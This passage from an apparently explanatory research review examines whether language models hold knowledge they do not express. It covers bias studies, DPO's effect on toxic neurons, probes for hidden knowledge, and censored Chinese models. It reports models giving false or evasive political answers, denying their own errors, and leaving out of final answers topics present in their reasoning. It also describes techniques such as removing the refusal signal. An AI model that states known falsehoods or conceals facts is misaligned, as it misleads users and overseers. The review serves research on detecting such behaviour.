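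They looked for this inside the smaller, 8-billion-parameter models. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a new question that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. Activations from the assistant pushed the answer towards colour, while those from the base model did not strongly favour either answer. When they copied activations for names instead, those from the assistant pushed the answer towards race, so post-training had not removed the model's ability to represent race.

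Next, they strengthened the assistant's representation of race. Inserting activations for the two words from a context that was plainly about race lowered the rate of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples that treated the words as racial lowered it to 42.4%. If the earlier training had taught the assistant to hide a bias it already represented as racial, one would not necessarily expect strengthening that representation to help this much.

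However, the internal evidence and the clearest behavioural evidence come from different models. When asked directly, the smaller assistant agreed with 61.1% of the stereotyped associations, compared with 8.1% for the larger one, so its answers still looked biased. The further training may also have taught more than awareness, because at least some of the examples described racial inequality.

Whether the pairings are racial bias is also debatable. A model that treats "black" as a colour may pair it with "guilty" because English often uses dark colours for bad things. Sun and colleagues count these answers as biased because a reader could reasonably take them as racial. Answers that meet this definition can cause harm, but they do not show that the model applied a stereotype about people.

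### Later evidence on both explanations

Two other findings may show models noticing a bias they had missed. *Could you be wrong* (2025) revisits *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* and reports that ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word associations when asked afterwards whether it could be wrong. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some implicit bias falls when models reason before answering. But the follow-up question invites the model to find fault with its answer, and extra reasoning could equally help a model conceal a bias, so neither finding establishes that the model had missed the bias at first.

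Dialect bias is harder to explain this way. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the dialect versions worse, and the gap usually widened when both versions appeared together, by about half on average in DeepSeek-V3.

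The researchers also repeated the test with each tweet's dialect named in the prompt. If the models had been biased only because they failed to notice the dialect, naming it should have reduced the gap. Naming it did reduce the gap somewhat for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 when the models rated tweets separately. But when the models compared the two versions side by side, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini became more biased. Kondapally and colleagues conclude that overt bias is generally at least as large as covert bias.

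Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two studies define overt bias differently. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing the model any text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues gave it a text and named the dialect. Models can describe African Americans favourably as a group and still rate a tweet labelled as African American English lower. The newer result does show that bias can remain when the subject is explicit, so concealment cannot be the whole explanation either.

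In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in two experiments. The first used short biographies that differed only in the person's name. The second used texts with the same meaning, written in either African American English or standard English. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was hireable.

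When asked about hireability, the models answered yes 3.1 percentage points more often for Black names than for White names, but 30.5 points less often for texts in African American English than for texts in standard English. They were also 77 points less likely to call the African American English texts professional. Each difference was in the same direction for all 19 models.

Törnberg suggests that developers correct the forms of bias that are easiest to audit, such as lower hiring scores for Black names, and leave less visible ones largely uncorrected. This would explain the gap between names and dialect even if the models hide nothing. It would also explain why some negative associations remained even with names. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. But like other audits of finished assistants, the study cannot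 show what post-training changed. Its results also leave out refusals, which made up many of the missing answers from Google's Gemini models on negative traits.

Some of the disadvantage may also come from poorer handling of the dialect itself. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), rewriting reasoning problems in African American English lowered models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while changes such as typing noise lowered it by at most 1.2 points. In the middle layers, though, the models' activations were very similar for the dialect and standard versions. Similar activations can still differ in a small but important way, so this does not show whether the activations encoded who was likely to be writing.

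### What would decide between them

A better test would give the same dialect texts to a base model and the assistant trained from it. Researchers would first check whether the assistant represents the writer as Black while it makes its judgement, for instance with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. They would then strengthen or weaken that representation and see whether the judgement changes.

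If the assistant represents race more weakly than the base model does, and strengthening that representation makes its judgements fairer, the better explanation is that it fails to detect the writer's race. If the assistant already represents the writer as Black and still gives a worse rating, a failure to detect race does not explain the rating. That result alone would not establish concealment, because post-training may never have addressed judgements of this kind.

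To show concealment, researchers would have to look at the favourable answers instead. They would need to find that the assistant still represents the base model's negative associations when asked directly about African Americans, and that post-training changes keep those associations out of the reply. Undoing only those changes should then bring the negative answers back. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of awareness using ambiguous colour words, but none of these studies ran both sets of checks on dialect.

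## Reading weights and activations

Other researchers examine a model's internal workings instead of its answers. They need access to its activations and its *weights*, the numbers that training sets. They can then compare a model before and after post-training, or search a finished model for knowledge its answers do not show.

### Small changes in many neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small base model from 2019, to avoid toxic language. The training data was 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, with one ordinary and one toxic continuation in each pair.

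Each layer of GPT-2 contains thousands of *neurons*. A neuron compares the model's current internal state with a fixed pattern, and the closer the match, the higher its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the state. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose additions make swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of these neurons' lists from the state in the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic language.

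DPO lowered toxicity further, to 0.208, but barely changed the weights. Lee and colleagues measured this with *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity between old and new weights was above 0.99 everywhere in the model, including the toxic neurons. But those neurons activated less, because the state that reached them matched their patterns less closely.

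Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to this shift. More than 70,000 neurons come before one of the most toxic ones. If each moved the state by 0.0001 in the same direction, the total movement would be about 7, even though no single neuron changed noticeably. Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were small and spread across many neurons because DPO penalises moving away from the old model. They conclude that the training bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text but did not remove it.

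*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) found this account incomplete. The researchers took GPT-2 medium and three larger models before DPO and set the activations of each model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting toxic neurons, this change should have reproduced most of its effect. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores.

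| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed the state further away from toxicity than before, and the rest pushed it towards toxicity. The drop in toxic text was the net result of these opposing changes.

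Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups, according to whether they promote or oppose toxic language and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Changing all four groups together reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect, and in two models it reduced toxicity more than DPO did. This somewhat overstates how well the four groups explain DPO's effect, because they exclude every neuron that DPO shifted toward toxicity.

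In a further experiment, the researchers changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, lowering those that promote toxic language and raising those that oppose it. The experiment used no information from the trained models. It reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though the models became somewhat worse at continuing ordinary text. Small changes spread across many neurons can therefore be enough to change what a model writes.

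Both studies suggest that DPO suppressed toxic language without erasing the model's ability to produce it. But toxicity is a way of writing, and neither study tested whether a model still stored a fact it had learned not to state. The similarity of the weights is also weak evidence by itself, since it was equally high in parts of the model unrelated to toxicity.

### Where models store facts

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their post-trained versions pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. They then copied activations from the true statement into the model while it processed the false one, one layer and word position at a time. If copying an activation pushed the answer towards "true", they counted that layer and position as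 a place where the model stores the relevant knowledge.

The maps of these places were nearly identical before and after post-training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations between the two maps were about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, including one drawn from post-training data. Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained model almost always had the expected effect, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and also develops new ones.

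This makes it less likely that post-training generally erases facts or moves them elsewhere. However, the researchers scaled each map to its own range, so the correlations compare where the effects occurred more than how strong they were. The statements were also simple and harmless, and facts that refusal training specifically targets might behave differently.

Du and colleagues also compared *directions*, patterns in the activations that distinguish one set of inputs from another, between base and post-trained models. The direction separating true statements from false ones was very similar in both, but the direction separating harmful requests from harmless ones, which they used to study refusal, was not. Post-training seems to have changed how these models handle requests more than how they represent whether a statement is true.

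### Internal signals for refusal

In 2024, researchers traced refusal to a simple signal in models' activations. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal have different signals. They studied 11 kinds in three assistants of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. These involved safety, inappropriate content, missing information, abilities the model lacks, or harmless requests that it wrongly declines.

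For each kind of refusal, they averaged the model's activations just before its reply, once over prompts that call for that kind and once over harmless prompts that the model should answer. The difference between the two averages gave a direction for that kind. In Gemma-2-9B, two such directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, though for several pairs it was close to zero. Two random directions in a space this large would nearly always have a similarity close to zero, so most kinds of refusal overlap substantially without being the same. Safety refusals were more like one another than like refusals over missing information or abilities.

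To see what the signals share, Joad and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features common to the different kinds of refusal, and many others that appeared in only one or a few kinds. Some of these matched a style, such as a brief "I don't understand", and others matched a subject, such as legal disclaimers. They conclude that the differences mainly shape how a model refuses. A refusal that cites missing abilities may therefore differ from one that cites harm both internally and in its wording.

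These signals concern the decision to refuse, so finding one does not show that the model contains an answer to withhold.

There is also evidence against the broader idea that safety training occupies its own part of a model. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They identified the main directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights. They then trained the models further on either mathematics problems or harmful examples, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions.

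The directions strengthened the effects of both harmful and mathematics training more than random directions did. If they were specific to safety, they should have mattered mainly for the harmful training. The changes from harmful training also overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with the original alignment. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness depend on the same internal structure, and that filtering out the harmful part of a change would also reduce useful ability.

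Ponkshe and colleagues found similar overlap in activations. Two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics problems. This result is compatible with the refusal signals, since two groups of points can lie on the same sheet of paper but in different corners. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether harmful and useful prompts share a sheet, while Joad and colleagues measured the distance between the groups' centres. A probe might therefore still be able to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

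### Measuring hidden knowledge

Comparing versions of a model does not reveal whether it contains a particular answer that it fails to give. *Inside-Out*, the study in which a model failed to produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, offers a way to measure this. For a given question, it pairs each correct answer with each plausible but wrong one. It then grades a method for scoring answers by the share of pairs in which the method scores the correct answer higher.

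An *external* method uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words, while an *internal* method can also use the model's activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal method ranks the answers clearly better than every external method.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. For Gemma-2-9B, the study shows two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

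| Scoring method | Type | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | External | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | External | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer true when asked | External | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe | Internal | 8 of 8 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three assistants, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade them all. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the assistant could answer.

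The probe did better than the best external method for every assistant and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best external method ranked 50% of pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the assistant had never produced it.

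The definition requires a comparison with every external method, but the study tested only three, so a better method might shrink the gap. The probe also learned from answers marked right or wrong and the external methods did not, so some of its advantage may come from those extra examples.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, challenge the usual interpretation of gaps between probes and answers. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small assistant, 1,200 logic questions, each asking for a one-word answer on whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually from a positive statement to a negative one or the reverse. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

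A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones much better. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of the test's 30 logical structures, measured its performance on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The probe had an *AUC* of 0.964. This is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC resembles the grade in *Inside-Out*, except that the two items in a pair can come from different questions.

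The researchers then checked whether they needed the probe. Just before a model picks a word, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible word. The *logit margin* is the score for YES minus the score for NO, and the model answers YES when the margin is above zero. The margin had an AUC of 0.887 without any extra training. But the model answered YES all 1,200 times, with an average margin 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

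The table illustrates the problem with six invented margins.

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold at 0 | Answer with threshold at 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.0 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 2.8 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.6 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 2.4 | YES | NO |

With the threshold at zero, the model gets three of the six right. Its margins still rank eight of the nine valid–invalid pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.89. Moving the threshold to 2.7 raises the score to five of six with no other change to the model.

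In the real test, a threshold of about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose the threshold using 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, as they had with the probe. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well, and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved to almost exactly zero, the ranking of the conclusions stayed largely the same, and accuracy rose to 81.4%. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, which suggests that reasoning does more than correct the threshold.

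Villuri and colleagues repeated the test on larger models from the same family.

| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ordinary answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008, so in the larger models almost everything the probe could read was also in the logits. The largest model's ordinary answers were less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model's, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

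Some of the probe's performance also came from something other than logic. In the smallest model, a probe trained on activations for the conclusion without its premises still had an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many of the altered conclusions were less plausible in themselves. The premises mattered most when the altered conclusion used the same words with two roles swapped. The AUC on those items was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

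### Three explanations for an uninformative answer

When a model's answers carry no information, as when it always answers YES, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three explanations.

| Explanation | AUC of the logit margin | AUC of the probe | What should improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Unread knowledge | Near 0.5 | High | Using the model's activations |
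| No detectable knowledge | Low | Low | Neither of these |

They also call unread knowledge "concealment", by which they mean only that the final step from activations to answer does not use the information. The term does not imply any intention to hide it.

The smallest model always answered YES to the logic questions, mostly because its threshold was misplaced and slightly because its logits didn't reflect everything it knew. To check that their method could also detect a lack of knowledge, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. The model again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was almost no knowledge to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer but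 its logits didn't fully reflect it.

A model may represent knowledge in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, so a low probe score does not prove that the knowledge is missing. Some failures fall outside the three explanations. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margin's AUC in the 4-billion-parameter model fell to 0.03 in one arrangement. The model ranked nearly every pair backwards, so it had the information but attached it to the wrong letter, and moving the threshold could not correct this.

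Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. That holds for their logic questions, but a misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. *Inside-Out* measures only how answers are ranked, and adding the same amount to every answer's score would not change the ranking. Its probe also did better than an external method that used the model's probability of calling an answer true, which is similar to the logit margin. Recalling an obscure fact and checking a conclusion against its premises may fail for different reasons.

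### Clues in the answer text

A probe can also succeed by detecting features visible in the written answer. Villuri and colleagues showed this by having models write their own conclusions and comparing probes on the models' activations with a simple classifier that saw only 10 features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the simple classifier had an AUC of 0.947 or 0.970, depending on how strictly the judges marked the answers, compared with 0.818 or 0.837 for the probe. Combining the two gave no improvement. These models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a probe could predict many errors by detecting incomplete answers, even if the model contained no information about the right answer.

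The same problem could affect the caffeine question. If a model's wrong answers are usually vague and its right answers usually contain a number, a probe that detects numbers will appear to detect correctness. But it would score "900 milligrams" as highly as "400 milligrams".

Poor marking can make probes look better than they are. This happened when the researchers marked answers by counting keywords, because the presence of keywords is a visible feature of the text. Testing the probe on new kinds of question did not expose the error, since the same marking rule applied there too. When two language models judged the answers strictly, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

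*Inside-Out* avoids some of this by comparing short answers to the same question, most of which are names of the same type. But it has no baseline that uses only the text of the answers, so it cannot show how much such clues contributed.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported that choosing answers with a signal computed from 50 labelled examples gave correct answers much more often than using the model's own probabilities. But the signals from different tests were nearly unrelated, and a signal from one type of task did not work on another, as one would expect if each signal partly captured how correct answers look in a particular test. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its original gains are not reliable evidence of hidden knowledge.

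### Gaps in models without preference training

*Inside-Out* tested only assistants, so it cannot separate the effects of post-training from limits that the base models already had.

In principle, preference training could misplace a threshold. Under the reweighting formula from the first section, training shifts the log odds between two answers by the gap in their rewards divided by β. If a reward model always scored YES 1 point higher than NO and β were 0.5, every margin would rise by 2. The model would say YES more often but rank the conclusions in the same order as before.

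Villuri and colleagues checked two base models and found that the smaller one was already biased towards YES, so post-training did not create the bias. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B answered YES nearly every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero and an AUC of 0.91. The 4-billion-parameter base model had almost no bias and was 91.4% accurate. Post-training may have strengthened the bias in the small model, where the average margin rose to 4.6 standard deviations, but the base models and assistants received the questions in different formats, which could also explain the increase.

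In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied whether models without preference training express doubt. They trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on Classical Chinese texts and gave it no further training. They then measured its *perplexity* on prompts about real and invented historical events. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

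Average perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones, and 132.8 for real events with an invented detail, such as a famous poet presenting the art of flying to the court. The full descriptions of the real events appeared at most once in the training text, so the model had not memorised them through repetition. But some of the invented combinations of names and actions never appeared in that text, so the difference may reflect unfamiliar wording as well as knowledge of what happened.

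The model distinguished familiar from unfamiliar subjects internally, but it did not hedge more on unfamiliar ones. Expressions of doubt appeared in 3.5% of its answers to questions outside its knowledge and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. Chen and colleagues trace this to the training texts, where a speaker may say "This foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a confident answer. They treat the difference as only suggestive because it comes from seven stages of a single training run.

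They ran similar tests on four sizes of GPT-2 in English and three Japanese models. Six of the eight models predicted real history better than invented history, and the two exceptions were small Japanese models. None of the eight hedged significantly more on questions outside its knowledge. These results concern unexpressed doubts rather than withheld facts, but they show that a mismatch between a model's internal state and its wording can arise without preference training.

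They also affect how to interpret Zhou and colleagues' finding that preference training made models express less doubt. If a base model's hedges mostly copy habits in its training text, removing them may lose little useful information. However, Chen and colleagues tested models with at most about 1.6 billion parameters, and larger base models may hedge more appropriately.

It is also unclear how post-training changes a model's confidence internally. Du and colleagues examined *entropy neurons*, which help control how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so they do not explain the change in confidence.

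To attribute a gap to refusal or preference training, researchers would need to show that it is larger in the assistant than in its base model, using the same probe and external measures on questions that the training affected. None of these studies did this for questions that an assistant refuses. Politically censored models offer a closer test because the affected subjects are easier to identify, and researchers have also tried lie-detection probes on them.

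## Tests on politically censored models

Many leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies. China's rules for generative AI require models to conform to state ideology. When users ask about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, these models often refuse, evade the question or give false answers. The models are useful for research on suppressed knowledge because researchers can check their answers against publicly known facts.

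The models also occasionally answer correctly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) take this as evidence that the models contain the facts and that training suppresses them. A correct answer such as Charter 08, the manifesto that Liu Xiaobo helped write before his detention in 2008, is unlikely to be a guess. Researchers can instead study models with artificial secrets planted in them, but Casademunt and colleagues note that planting a secret can make it unusually easy to find.

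### Refusals, omissions and false statements

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *hard censorship*, an explicit refusal over political content, from *soft censorship*, in which the model answers but leaves facts out, frames them selectively or rewrites history. Asked how government policy has affected Uyghur cultural traditions, a model could refuse to discuss it, or it could describe traditional festivals without mentioning restrictions on the Uyghur language in schools. In an example from Casademunt and colleagues, Qwen3-32B instead claimed that the government had always protected these traditions.

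A refusal shows the user that something is missing, but to notice an omission, the user has to know roughly what a full answer would contain. A fluent false answer is even harder to notice because it seems to settle the question. In the experiments described earlier, people tended to rely on plain statements and sometimes preferred even a wrong answer to a refusal.

Automated tests can miss censored answers that contain no explicit refusal. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) quote a Qwen model's reply that public discourse in China "remains vibrant". A program that detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count this as an ordinary answer, so they used another language model as the judge. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), 23% of the models' political answers in Chinese were deflections or heavily qualified, compared with 2%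 in English. Counting only explicit refusals would therefore understate the censorship, especially in Chinese.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China. Ten of the models treated these claims much like other political content. The paper attributes some of the failures to the hosting companies' filters rather than to the models.

### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

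Casademunt and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in detail. They used 90 questions on 12 topics, including Tibet, Hong Kong and the Great Leap Forward.

To get reference answers, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that answers accurately on these topics, each question 20 times. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three of the answers and a different model judged it correct, which left over 1,500 facts. The censored models then answered each question ten times. A judge model identified the refusals and recorded whether each remaining answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact.

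Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the facts per answer on average, contradicted at least one in 37% of its answers and refused outright only 6% of the time. The smaller model mentioned 14% of the facts, contradicted at least one in 45% of its answers and refused 18% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini mentioned 82% and contradicted at least one in 4% of its answers, but it had an advantage because the reference facts came from its own answers.

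The researchers also pooled the ten answers to each question, counting a fact as mentioned if correct mentions outnumbered contradictions. By this measure, Qwen3-32B mentioned 69% of the facts without any special method.

### Results by method

The researchers tried several ways to get more truthful answers. The table shows the results for single answers, where "false" means the answer contradicted at least one reference fact.

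| Method | Qwen3-32B: facts mentioned | Qwen3-32B: false answers | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts mentioned | Qwen3-VL-8B: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 36.6% | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Asking for honesty | 57.2% | 35.2% | 17.3% | 36.2% |
| Showing truthful examples | 72.3% | 20.7% | 33.7% | 48.4% |
| Training on unrelated honesty data | 55.4% | 32.9% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| Shifting activations towards truthfulness | 61.8% | 24.8% | 23.0% | 46.4% |
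| Removing the refusal signal | 61.2% | 23.4% | 24.5% | 57.8% |
| Continuing plain text instead of a chat | 53.5% | 16.9% | 29.2% | 29.4% |

Asking for honesty helped least overall. The smaller model gave fewer false answers, but its refusals rose from 18% to 35%, so it may have given fewer false answers only because it answered less often.

Truthful examples worked best for getting honest answers from Qwen3-32B. The examples covered general knowledge, not the censored topics, so they could not have supplied the missing facts. Their truthfulness may not have mattered much, because filling the conversation with random chat replies also made the answers noticeably more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the censorship may weaken in longer conversations.

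Training on unrelated honesty data worked best for the smaller model, raising the share of facts it mentioned from 14% to 52%. The share that appeared in at least one of its ten answers rose from 26% to 73%. Training on ordinary chat data also helped, perhaps by partly undoing the censorship training. The added facts must have come from the model itself, because the training data did not include them. The model still contradicted at least one fact in 37% of its answers.

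Removing the internal signal for refusal had opposite effects on the two models. In the smaller one, refusals fell from 18% to under 1%, but false answers rose by 12 percentage points. Many refusals apparently became false answers, so a drop in refusals is poor evidence that a model has become more truthful.

Two of the simplest methods also worked on much larger models. Giving DeepSeek-R1 truthful examples raised the share of facts it mentioned from 15% to 74% and lowered its rate of false answers from 38% to 13%. Qwen3.5-397B improved less. Its share of facts mentioned rose from 25% to 45%, and it still gave false answers 31% of the time.

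No method removed all the falsehoods. Even with the best method for each of the two original models, the pooled answers from Qwen3-32B contradicted 8% of the facts more often than they stated them, and those from the smaller model did so for 20%. Either the methods were too weak to bring out those facts, or the models had learned only a false version of them.

### How the choice of questions affects the scores

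The researchers chose the 90 questions from a pool of 960. Qwen3-32B answered each question in the pool five times, and another model scored every answer 0 if it was false, 50 if it was a refusal and 100 if it was correct. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, within limits for each topic, and set ten aside for tuning their methods.

A question that Qwen3-32B always refused would average 50, while one with three false answers and two correct ones would average 40 and be more likely to make the list. This selection favours falsehoods over refusals, which partly explains why Qwen3-32B refused so rarely in the main test. The 6% refusal rate does not measure how often the model refuses political questions in general.

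If the model sometimes answered a question correctly, that is evidence that it had at least some of the relevant facts. There is no such evidence for questions it always refused, so the success of these methods may not extend to them. Casademunt and colleagues expect that removing the refusal signal would work very well on these questions. But removing it led to more falsehoods in the smaller model, so fewer refusals might not mean more truthful answers on these questions either.

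Questions that the model answered falsely every time got the lowest scores. Those answers could reflect suppression, invention by a model that never learned the facts, or repetition of an official account from its training text. The scores alone do not distinguish these explanations, and the later tests help only when a method brings out facts that the model had not stated before.

### Models judging their own answers

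Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether censored models could recognise their own untruthful answers. They showed each model its earlier answers as if another model had written them, and asked it to judge their accuracy. In a second test, they asked the model whether its last answer contained errors or bias. They also trained linear probes on the models' activations.

The table gives *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of untruthful answers the method flagged and the share of truthful answers it passed. Guessing would score about 50%.

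| Judge | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Same model, told that another model wrote the answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Same model, asked to admit its own errors | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

When told that its own answers came from another model, Qwen3-32B judged them nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. It flagged 96% of the untruthful answers, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 99%, but also flagged 29% of the truthful ones. The 29% figure is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, because Qwen3-32B gave few truthful answers.

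The smaller model judged answers much less accurately when it was told that they were its own and asked to admit any errors. It reported errors in 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones. Its denial of an error is therefore weak evidence that the answer was true.

Good judgements, like correct multiple-choice answers, do not show that a model could have written the correct answer itself. The untruthful group also included answers that left out at least half the facts without contradicting any, so the model may have flagged some of them for being vague. It might also have flagged answers because they sounded like official statements. A stricter test would pair true and false answers written in the same official tone.

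The probes have a similar weakness, because they may have been detecting something other than truth in the political answers. Casademunt and colleagues trained them on identical true statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. On TruthfulQA, a standard set of true and false answers, the probes had AUCs of only 0.61 for Qwen3-32B and 0.53 for the smaller model, barely above chance. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports that more complex probes, trained on far more varied data, also detected false political answers from well-known open-weight models under pressure to lie.

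### Visible reasoning and final answers

With a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1, researchers can look for content that appears in the written reasoning but not in the final answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They used DeepSeek's own API to ask DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China.

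In this audit, the DeepSeek interface gave a hard refusal, either an error message or an empty reply, on only 12 topics. On another 72 topics, 11% of the total, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. Most of these evasive answers involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. Neither hard refusals nor evasive answers occurred on any of 20 non-sensitive comparison topics.

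Counting words is a rough measure of suppression. An answer can discuss a subject without repeating the words in the question, or repeat them while leaving out every important fact. Qiu and colleagues looked for words from the question, so reasoning that only restated the question would contain them. Finding those words in the reasoning but not in the answer shows that the answer moved away from the topic, but not that the reasoning contained facts the answer left out.

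Qiu and colleagues tried to address this by giving the reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and comparing its answer with the original one. On many topics, the original answer left out words that DeepSeek-V3 included, such as "government", "data" and "transparency". But "objective" and "dimension" were also among the most common missing words, so DeepSeek-V3 may have caused part of the difference by repeating planning language from the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 may also be censored, in which case the comparison would miss some of the suppression. Because the researchers used the company's interface, they could not tell whether the model or a separate filter changed the answer.

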